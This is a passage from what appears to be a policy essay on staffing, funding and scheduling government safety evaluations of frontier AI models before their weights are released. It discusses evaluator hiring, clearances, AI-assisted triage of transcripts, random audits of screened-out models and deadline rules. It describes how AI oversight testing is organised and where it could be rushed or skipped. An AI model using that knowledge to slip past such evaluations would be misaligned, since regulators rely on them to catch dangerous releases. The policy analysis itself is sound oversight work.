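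Kratsios wants experts to serve "tours of duty". This would bring in people who know current training methods, but short tours leave many posts vacant. If 48 testers each served two years, 24 would leave every year. If hiring and clearing a replacement took six months, an average of 12 posts would be vacant, or one and a half teams. Four-year tours would halve that. A tester who plans to return to industry also has a reason not to upset a future employer. The law should therefore bar testers from working on a recent employer's models and require a waiting period before they join a company they have evaluated.

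Security clearances account for much of the hiring delay. Representative Gottheimer argued in November that outside testing organisations lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reported. He was defending his own bill, but private labs do need the government to sponsor their staff for clearances. Most of an evaluation, including the adversarial fine-tuning, requires no classified information, so an evaluator could reduce the delay by hiring people for unclassified work first and seeking clearances for perhaps one in four.

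Congress could also avoid civil-service pay altogether. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, which a private organisation runs under contract for the government. Such centres can usually pay more than an agency and hire faster, and developers would not be their customers. Setting one up would take a year or more, so it can't solve the problem of the first 180 days.

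IFP favours a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies and philanthropies could support the agency's work and pay for fellowships. Money from AI developers would bring back the conflict of interest that public funding was meant to avoid. The foundation could accept their donations for general training but not for paying the people who evaluate their models.

### Automation and triage

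Software can run the tests, grade many of the answers and search the records, but people still have to understand the results. IFP describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem, guessed by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. If each of 2,000 runs took 20 minutes to read, the reading would take 667 hours, or about 17 of the team's 48 person-weeks. If an AI model picked out the 10% of runs most worth reading, it would take less than two.

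The team should also read a random sample of the other runs, because software most easily misses rare failures. It should run the reading model inside the secure facility, since sending unpublished outputs to an outside company's servers could leak them. An open-weight model is well suited to this.

IFP seems optimistic in expecting evaluations to last many years before they need major updates, which would let staff move from building tests to running them. Claude Mythos Preview has already finished UK AISI's industrial control simulation, which no earlier model had done. Once many models can finish a test, it no longer distinguishes the dangerous ones, so building tests is a permanent cost.

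Triage would save more than automation. If all 28 families had the cheap screen and only the seven most worrying had a full evaluation, the annual cost would fall from $45 million to about $14.5 million, and the average number of people at work from 26 to 13. These savings are the practical case for the proportionality that Mougán and colleagues recommend. Triage would bring the cost almost within CAISI's present budget, but would leave CAISI no money for anything else.

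The saving depends on how often the screen misses a dangerous model. If 5 percent of families are dangerous and the screen misses a tenth of those, it would miss one about every seven years. That may be too many when the release is permanent. The regulator could give two of the 21 screened-out families a full evaluation each year, chosen at random, for about $3.2 million. These evaluations would catch few of the misses, but over several years they would show whether the screen was working. Developers also could never be sure that a low score would exempt them from a full evaluation.

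### When the queue is longer than the deadline

Suppose four teams are all busy when a fifth model arrives, and the first team will be free in 35 days. The model's six-week evaluation would end on day 77, 17 days after the latest deadline in the American AI Security Act. By then, the developer could have published the weights through deemed clearance under that bill.

The regulator can prevent some of this by taking bookings. Developers know months ahead when a large model will finish training, so they could reserve a slot and pay a fee if they missed it without good reason. When two models compete for a team, the one with the more worrying screening result should go first. A small developer with a harmless model might then wait behind a series of dangerous ones, so developers should be allowed to release models that score well below the limit once the deadline passes.

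Accredited private labs could provide extra teams for busy months if the regulator paid them a retainer to keep staff available. IFP also mentions temporary staff from other agencies, but only as a stopgap. Without spare teams, officials will be tempted to cut tests to meet the deadline. The law should list the tests they may never skip, beginning with adversarial fine-tuning.

A government shutdown could clear many waiting models by default, because their review periods would expire while the testing office was closed. The shutdown in autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the American AI Security Act's normal 30-day review. Some national-security staff keep working during a shutdown, but a civilian testing office might not. The statute should pause the review period when funding lapses, and let the office carry over money from the levy so that it can stay open.

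For a model that screened near or above the limit, the clock should also stop while the model waits for an evaluation team, so that the weights stay private until somebody has tested them. Stopping the clock removes the pressure on the government to finish, so the law needs another penalty for lateness. The regulator could partly compensate the developer by refunding some of its charges for every week of delay, and report the number of late evaluations to Congress each quarter.
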